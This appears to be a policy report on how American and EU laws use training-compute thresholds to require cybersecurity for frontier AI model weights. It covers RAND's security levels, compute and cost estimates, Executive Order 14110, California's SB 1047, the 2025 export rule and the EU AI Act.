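# Compute thresholds in law that require cybersecurity for frontier AI model weights

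## Why laws tie the protection of model weights to training compute

A compute threshold in AI law is an amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a model's developer takes on extra legal duties. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain one, and some of the duties in each law concern theft of the model. Lawmakers could have based these duties on the money a developer spends on training, its revenue, or what the finished model can do. They chose computation largely because strong defences take years to build, and the amount of computation is one of the few things a developer knows about a model before it exists.

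### What a thief gains

A frontier AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer applies them. During training, software runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run and modify the model.

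*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains why the weights deserve protection ahead of a developer's other secrets. The weights are the product of everything expensive about developing a model: the data, the improvements in method, and a training run that cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those expenses, but needs the architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word).

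Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's control. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither for a copy that runs elsewhere. Other safeguards are built into the weights, but a thief could remove them and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares theft to a developer's deliberate release of the weights, but considers it worse because closed models are more capable on average and a thief has no reputation or business to lose.

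Once a copy of a model's weights has leaked or been stolen, the developer cannot get it back. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025. Thefts may have gone undisclosed, however, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

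Developers have other secrets worth stealing, especially their methods. But an engineer can take a method out of the company simply by remembering it, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that such insights, unlike weights, generally do not exist as a single digital artifact. A legislature can sensibly order a company to guard weights because they are a terabyte-sized file kept in a limited number of places.

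### How much protection: RAND's five levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which attackers could use each. From this they built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
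| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Limits in hardware on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
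| SL5 | The most capable states, in the few operations to which they give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's scale does not specify which models need which security level. RAND offered the benchmarks for information, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a law that adopted them would have to make that assignment itself. It would also be relying on benchmarks about which experts disagree. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed substantively about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly the attackers covered by SL3, while others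 have made no public commitment on security.

The upper levels also take a long time to reach. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require, published on behalf of a non-profit task force that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It describes the attacker that SL5 must withstand as the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft deals first with measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and security features in AI chips, because nobody can add these at short notice. If a duty to reach SL5 began only when a model turned out to be dangerous, the protection would therefore come years too late.

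### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, because most of the operations are of that type. This total differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

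A developer can estimate the total from two numbers in its plans. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Hence the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. The approximation agrees with one of the worked examples that the European Commission (2025) attached to its guidelines on the AI Act. As reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens.

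Training a much larger model, with 400 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Training it on 45 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens.

When a model is this close to the threshold, the choice of which operations to count can determine whether it crosses. After the main run ("pre-training"), developers improve a model further by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure it again each time. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act instead counts everything meant to enhance the model before deployment, including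 the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute of the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. An extra 1% would leave the 40-trillion-token model below 10^26, but an extra 14% would bring it to 1.09 × 10^26. These percentages date from 2024, before reinforcement learning became a large stage of training, so the choice of what to count probably matters more today.

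According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission's guidelines also let a developer work out training compute by tracking the use of its chips instead of calculating from the model's architecture. In principle, multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and the speed they actually sustain gives the same total.

### From compute to cost

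The second method can also be used to estimate the price of training. In another of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take about 57 million chip-hours, or about 26,000 chips running for three months. A less efficient run, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, would take about 69 million chip-hours.

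The price of renting an H100 fell between 2023 and late 2025, then rose again. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts a one-year contract at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the same contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By August 2026 the data firm Silicon Data put the price at nearly $3, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Renting on demand costs more, with the cloud company Nebius charging $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

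| H100 rental price | Dollars per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023, one-year contract (midpoint) | 3.05 | $174 million | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| October 2025, one-year contract | 1.70 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP |
| March 2026, one-year contract | 2.35 | $134 million | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| August 2026, Silicon Data | about 3.00 | $171 million | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
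| October 2026, Nebius on demand | 4.50 | $256 million | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column shows what happens to a threshold written in dollars, such as the $100 million that California's vetoed SB 1047 set alongside its compute threshold. As rents fell between 2023 and late 2025, the compute of the largest model that a developer could train for under $100 million nearly doubled. It fell again when rents rose. The same training run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would have cost just under $100 million in October 2025 and well over that five months later. Costs should fall over longer periods. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, though the experience of 2026 suggests that regulators can't count on a decline in any particular year.

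None of these figures is precise. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^26 operations at only $70 million in 2024, assuming a chip rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their figure also implies chips nearly 50% faster than those in the Commission's example. Large developers often own their chips or hold long contracts, so a cost threshold needs a rule about whose prices apply. The figures all cover a single training run and exclude salaries and earlier experiments.

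### The case for a compute trigger

A security requirement triggered by a model's abilities would directly address what a thief could do with the model, but it would take effect too late to protect the weights during training. Developers can test abilities only once there are weights to steal. They save copies of the weights throughout a training run that can last months, and a late copy may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final one.

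Developers estimate a large run's training compute in advance, whether or not a law requires it, because a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips needs a budget and a schedule. Heim and Koessler conclude that a developer that knows the figure beforehand can have strong protection in place for the run itself. EU law also relies on advance estimates. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of expecting that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

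Heim and Koessler list further advantages of compute as a measure. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the architecture or the data. Because using more compute costs more, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, since a developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker model. This seems right for large cuts in compute but doubtful near the threshold. The developer of the 45-trillion-token model above could fall outside the law by dropping about 8% of its data, and the model would lose very little ability.

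The main objection to using training compute is that it is only a rough guide to a model's danger, as Heim and Koessler concede. They say compute correlates loosely with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates loosely with its capabilities, which in turn correlate loosely with risk. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt. They make an exception for a few precautionary measures, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

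Weight security fits that exception better than most safeguards do. A company cannot recover weights that were stolen before its tests gave alarming results, but it can relax its security if the tests show that the model is harmless. However, Heim and Koessler also hold that a cruder measure should trigger less costly requirements. By that principle, requiring SL3 for every model above some amount of compute is a defensible precaution, but SL5, which involves isolated networks and purpose-built facilities, is hard to justify by compute alone.

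### What to ask of each law

The laws differ in what they measure, which may be compute, cost, revenue, capability, or some combination. They also differ in when the duty begins. It may begin when the developer plans the training run, when the run crosses the threshold, or only when the model is released to the public. The later it begins, the longer the weights exist without legal protection. The required level of security also varies. A law may specify the kind of attacker that the defences must stop, as RAND's levels do, or it may require only "adequate" or "reasonable" protection, which leaves the exact standard open to dispute. Finally, the laws differ in who checks compliance and what power they have to punish violations.

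A duty to protect model weights is different from a duty to report how they are protected. Heim and Koessler's summary of the two rules they studied shows the contrast. The 2023 US executive order had companies report the measures they took to secure their weights, while the EU AI Act has providers ensure the cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure. Heim and Koessler blur this distinction once, when their introduction lists securing the weights among the order's requirements. A company with poor security breaches a duty to protect from the first day, but it can fully satisfy a duty to report by accurately describing its poor security.

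## The American rules that were revoked or vetoed, 2023 to 2025

Between October 2023 and January 2025, American officials and legislators wrote a presidential order, a California bill and an export regulation that each used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute to determine which models' weights needed attention. No government enforces any of them today. Their requirements for developers differed considerably, and later laws borrowed from all three.

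### Executive Order 14110: a duty to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing certain powerful models or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the weights, disclose who owned and possessed the weights, and explain how they defended the training process against sophisticated threats. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers or malicious users. The order set no minimum standard for the companies' defences.

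The legal basis probably explains why Biden's order required companies to report how they guarded their weights but not to guard them better. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and the provision that the Commerce Department later cited allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony about industries that matter to national defence. He would have needed some other authority to require stronger security.

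The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly by what they can do. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery of software flaws for cyberattacks. Because nobody can apply this definition to a model that does not exist yet, Biden told the Secretary to work out technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the order used compute as a substitute for judging capability, and the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

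For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the interim figure was 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general figure. At 2023 to 2026 chip rental prices, 10^23 operations cost between $97,000 and $256,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Section 4.2 of the order contains no explanation for the difference, but the likely reason is that a small model trained on genetic sequences could be directly relevant to biological weapons, whereas a small general model could not.

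Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real clusters sustain perhaps half their theoretical speed or less, so the government would have known about any site that could train a reportable model in about a month.

The Secretary had 90 days to impose the reporting duty. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and industrial surveys, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Four times a year, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would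 then send questions, including some about how the company protected its model weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

The bureau also settled some points of counting that Biden had left open. It defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It left biological models to a separate survey. The draft also dropped the condition that a model be "dual-use", so any training run above 10^26 operations would trigger the rule.

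The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and the figure of 10^26 was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The rule would have taken the companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the reliance on computing thresholds.

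The bureau wanted the security information partly to judge which models were safe enough to build into military products, and partly to decide whether the government should step in. The rule also provided six months' notice of a large training run, which is earlier than most later laws provide. But if a company's answers revealed a weakness, the rule gave the government no power to correct it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The bureau had not finished the reporting rule, and the instruction to write it lapsed with the order.

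### SB 1047: which models the bill covered

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced a more demanding bill in California in February 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their weights as well as describe the protection. The version that both houses passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until the end of 2026, a newly trained model would have been covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million.

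Wiener's first version, from April 2024, had a wider trigger with no cost condition. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, what 10^26 operations achieved in 2024. This second test would have kept up with progress in training methods, since a developer in 2026 might need far fewer operations to equal a 2024 model. But it was much harder to apply, because a developer can calculate operations from its plans but can only guess at benchmark scores before training. Critics also pointed out that the test would catch more developers each year, as methods improved and once-exceptional performance became ordinary.

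Wiener dropped the test during the summer and added the $100 million floor. In August he added a floor of $10 million for fine-tuned models. Progress would have brought cheaper models into the class under the April text, but under the final text it would have let larger models out, because the same $100 million buys more computation as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a floor that starts at about 10^26 operations reaches 4 × 10^26 in a little over four years. From 2026 the dollar figures would also have risen with inflation.

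The legislature specified that a developer would calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This removed the advantage of companies that own their chips. But a one-year contract for an H100 costs much less per hour than renting the same chip on demand, and the legislature did not specify which counts as the market price. A developer's choice between them could have decided whether the law applied to a run just above 10^26 operations.

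The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency, a department of the state's executive branch, to update the compute thresholds for new models and fine-tuned models by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have had to consider how much computation had gone into models already identified as likely to cause serious harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. A new Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor and four by the legislature's leaders, would then have had to approve the regulations. If the agency had missed the deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in place.

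But the agency could not change the dollar figures. Even if it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 operations, a model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt. So the power to adjust the threshold was more useful for raising it to exempt models that had proved harmless than for lowering it to cover dangerous models that were cheap to train.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train them further, so fine-tuning needed its own rules. The California Legislature classified fine-tuned models by compute and cost.

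| What someone does with a covered model | Status until the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | "Covered model derivative" |
| Fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, at a cost above $10 million | A new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer |
| Fine-tunes it with fewer operations, at a cost above $10 million | "Covered model derivative" |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Neither, if one reads the definition literally |

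The last row looks like a drafting error. The original developer had duties covering derivatives of its model, obviously to keep it responsible for cheap modifications by others. But the definition of a fine-tuned derivative contains the words "exceeds ten million dollars", which excludes nearly every fine-tuned model on the internet. A court might well have rejected that reading, because the legislature had asked for the act to be construed liberally. In the second row, the cost condition would have made no practical difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $29 million even at the lowest rental price of recent years.

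### The duty to protect weights, phrase by phrase

The security duty in section 22603(a)(1) required a developer to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before "beginning to initially train a covered model". These had to protect against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, and be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from advanced persistent threats.

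The act would have required developers to protect a model "before beginning to initially train" it, which is about as early as such a duty can start. The duty covered even the copies saved during the run. But a model became "covered" only once it had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so before training, a developer would have had to go by its own plan. Suppose a company plans a run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations with ordinary security. Late in the run the model is still improving, so the company adds more data and ends at 1.08 × 10^26. If the cost was also above $100 million, the company now has a covered model that it failed to protect in time. The act had no rule for this case. A cautious company would have complied from the start of any run that might come near the threshold, and that may have been the better result anyway.

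The text was also unclear about which stages of training counted. It defined fine-tuning separately, as further adjustment of a model already covered, and used "initial training" without defining it. It was therefore unclear whether a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would have qualified. The federal draft of the following month at least named reinforcement learning as a form of training, and SB 53 later counted it explicitly.

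American law uses the word "reasonable" where legislators cannot list every precaution in advance. A court then asks what a careful company in the same position would have done. The California Legislature's bill required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also required the Government Operations Agency to publish more specific guidance every year, starting by January 2027. A court deciding whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" could compare the developer's safety and security protocol, a written plan required by the bill, with those of developers of comparably powerful models.

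Under that comparison, a laboratory would find it harder to call its defences reasonable if a competitor had built stronger ones against foreign intelligence services, but if all the laboratories had stopped at defences against ordinary criminals, each could cite the others to justify its own. The comparison may not have applied to the security duty at all, because section 22603(a)(1) uses the term reasonable *protections*, while the list of factors uses reasonable *care*.

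The act would have used compute and cost to determine which developers had a duty to secure their models, and required protections "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model." This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. At the start of training, developers can only forecast those risks from earlier models and the size of the run. The act would also have required them to re-evaluate their protections every year, so a company could have relaxed its security if its trained model was harmless, and would have had to tighten it if the model turned out better than expected at designing pathogens.

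In the act's phrase "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors," an advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker who works on one target over a long period, often for a government. The act's definition mentions expertise, resources and the use of several methods at once, including physical entry and deception. This describes the attackers that SL4 on RAND's scale is meant to stop, and possibly those of SL5.

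The phrase does not establish that SB 1047 required SL4. It describes risks that a developer had to take into account, but the protections against them only had to be reasonable. A developer could not have ignored foreign intelligence services, but it could have argued that nobody can stop them completely at a tolerable cost. I read the whole sentence as setting the minimum for a dangerous model somewhere above SL3, though a court might have set it lower.

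### Theft reports, audits and penalties

A developer would have had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to California's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to believe that one had occurred. These incidents included the theft, escape or accidental release of model weights. Since states and companies rarely disclose such thefts, the requirement might have produced the first dependable record of them. But an incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. A company could therefore have not reported a theft if it believed that its model was incapable of causing such harm.

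From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, including with the security requirements. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report and give the Attorney General the full version on request. Once a model was in commercial or public use, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The California Legislature's bill would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computation to train a covered model and to assess whether they meant to train one, so the state would not have had to rely entirely on developers to count their own operations.

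Only the Attorney General could sue for breach of the security duty. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million. In August, Wiener had narrowed the penalty, as the AI developer Anthropic had asked, to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or property theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Stolen weights would presumably count as stolen property, but a developer with poor security and no known theft risked little more than a court order to improve. This makes the penalty poorly suited to protecting weights, because a fine imposed after a theft can't recover them.

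### The argument over the bill

The advocacy groups sponsoring SB 1047, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, argued alongside Wiener that the bill would require companies to do what they had already promised. In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others had pledged at the White House to invest in protecting unreleased weights. Such a promise is easy to break when a competitor is a few months ahead, and the people a stolen model might harm have no say in the decision. The bill's supporters also said that any company able to spend $100 million on one training run could afford to guard the result, and that those unable to spend that much had nothing to fear from the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, joined Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation.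 In August 2024, after the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The most serious objection came from people who publish model weights or build on published ones. A developer that releases weights cannot withdraw them, repair them or see what others do with them. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would enable a critical harm, so the developer would have had to predict what strangers would do with it. Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open weights in America, might have decided it was safest to stop publishing. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities and small companies, which cannot train such models themselves. On this view, the $100 million floor did little to help start-ups, because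 they could still lose access to the models they depended on even though the law did not apply to them.

The sponsors had a good answer to this objection for the most dangerous models, because it makes no sense to guard weights against spies and then publish them if they would help the spies' employers build a weapon. The objection is still largely valid for models whose danger is uncertain, but it applies less to the security duty than to the rest of the bill. That duty concerned *unauthorised* access and, for derivatives, only the copies that the developer controlled. A company that planned to publish its weights would have had to guard them until release, and could then have given everyone permission to access them.

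Start-ups and their investors, including Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, also worried about the word "reasonable". No court had ruled on the security of model weights, and there was no accepted standard. RAND's own experts disagreed about what would stop an attack by a leading nation-state. A developer would learn whether its defences had been reasonable only after a breach, from a court that already knew how the attack had worked. A company might therefore spend far too much on security, or move its training elsewhere. OpenAI made a related complaint in August. It argued that security against foreign states was a matter for Congress and that fifty states should not each write their own rule.

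Supporters replied that negligence law already required companies to take "reasonable" care, and that they could be sued for carelessness whether or not the bill passed. A fixed list of measures would have been clearer at first but soon out of date. Both points are correct, but they don't fully answer the complaint. Courts can apply a standard of reasonableness to hospitals and factories because they can draw on thousands of earlier cases and a settled professional practice, and weight security had neither in 2024. The state's guidance would have filled part of the gap, but it could have come up to two years after the duty began, and it would have been better to have it before.

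The AI researcher Andrew Ng pressed a broader objection, that a law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the general technology alone. This was the line of argument the governor took up.

### Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were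 developing.

Wiener said the same day that the veto left companies working on an extremely powerful technology without any binding restrictions from American policymakers. He noted that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also called it absurd to suggest that the bill was not based on evidence, since leading AI researchers had advised on it.

Of Newsom's two objections, the one about deployment hardly applies to model weights. It may be sensible to regulate a hospital's use of a model more strictly than a bookshop's, but the weights of a model that writes product descriptions need as much protection as those of an identical model that designs proteins, because a thief can use a stolen model for any purpose, whoever the developer's customers are.

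Newsom's point about smaller models is much stronger, and the bill did not fully meet it. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost floor would still have excluded the models he had in mind. Even so, the existence of dangerous small models is a reason to add a second trigger, as Biden had done for biological data, rather than leave large models unprotected in the meantime. How far later evidence on small, capable models supports Newsom is covered in a later section. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the duty to protect with a duty to publish a policy and follow it.

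### The export rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, his administration tied a specific set of security measures to the same compute figure. It did so through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025. Most of the rule concerned AI chip exports, but it also added model weights to the bureau's list of controlled technologies for the first time, as entry 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

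Exporting such weights from the United States, or re-exporting them from one foreign country to another, required a licence for every destination. The bureau reasoned that weights could be stolen or diverted even from a trustworthy company in an allied country. LexBlog reports that officials would presume that every application should be denied, but the bureau's introduction describes a review that weighs the destination, the model's performance and the security that the recipient agrees to provide. The control also covered some models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

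The security duty was a condition of an exception to the licence requirement. The exception allowed companies headquartered in the closest US allies to receive controlled weights without a licence, provided they did not store them in a country under the strictest restrictions. Perkins Coie explains that before using the exception, the exporter had to make sure the facility storing the weights had adopted three groups of measures: baseline security for chips and data, cybersecurity specific to AI, and standards for vetting and managing staff. The regulations set out these requirements in numbered paragraphs, whereas SB 1047 had left a court to decide what was reasonable.

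The Bureau of Industry and Security set further limits for data-centre operators it had approved in advance, known as validated end users. They could store controlled weights only in countries the bureau had listed, and needed its agreement to train controlled models anywhere else. They could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model just over the threshold. Foreign customers could still use a model over the internet, because they would receive its answers and not its weights.

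The rule left a gap in protection against theft because it applied only when weights left the country, and most American developers kept their most valuable weights at home. A company could store a model in a poorly defended building in Virginia without breaching the rule, and the export licence requirement would not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights there. The rule may even have given developers a reason to keep weights in the United States, where no equivalent standard applied. Because the duty depended on both compute and a move abroad, it could begin long after training had finished.

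On 13 May 2025, two days before the general compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody had to comply with it. The three groups of storage measures had a later date, 15 January 2026. The bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Jeffery Kessler, who headed the bureau, told his enforcement staff not to apply it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The controversy was mainly about chips and the ranking of countries that determined who could buy them, and neither of the bureau's stated reasons had much to do with weights.

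The announcement did not repeal the rule, however. After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling, GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, Pillsbury reports, so the department should have submitted that instruction to Congress. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked on 26 August 2026 still contains the limits on where approved operators may store weights.

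Exporters thus have a written federal standard for storing frontier weights that the government has said it will not enforce. The administration has since turned to capability to decide which models get federal attention. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an order under which developers may volunteer their models for government review before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* explains that a classified assessment of cyber capabilities, with no mention of training compute, will determine which models the order covers.

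## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty, from adoption to first enforcement

The European Union brought a duty to protect large models into force, while the American rules of 2023 to 2025 lapsed or went unenforced. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The security duty has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. At 2023 to 2026 chip rental prices, that much computation costs roughly $10 million to $26 million.

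The duty takes up less than a sentence of the Act. Developers have to look for the details in two documents from July 2025, the European Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, which leave some important questions open.

### From the threshold to the duty

The Act classes the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them under Article 51(2). A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article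 55(1)(d) requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 does not mention weights or theft, but recital 115 does. It lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Recitals are part of the Act's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

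The duty covers only general-purpose models. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It excludes models that do only narrow tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the weather. By the same reasoning, a model trained only on DNA sequences would fall outside the security duty even if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's order had covered such models from 10^23 FLOP.

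Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model also becomes a provider if that training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For a systemic-risk model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the one SB 1047 had set for fine-tuning.

### Leaving the class, and entering it from below

A provider can dispute the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. The European Commission expects the provider to show that the model is not, or will not be, among the most advanced, and accepts forecasts of benchmark results as well as actual scores. It does not accept the argument that safeguards make a dangerous model safe. If it did, a provider could use its strong security to gain an exemption from the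 cybersecurity duty.

The provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the obligations end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

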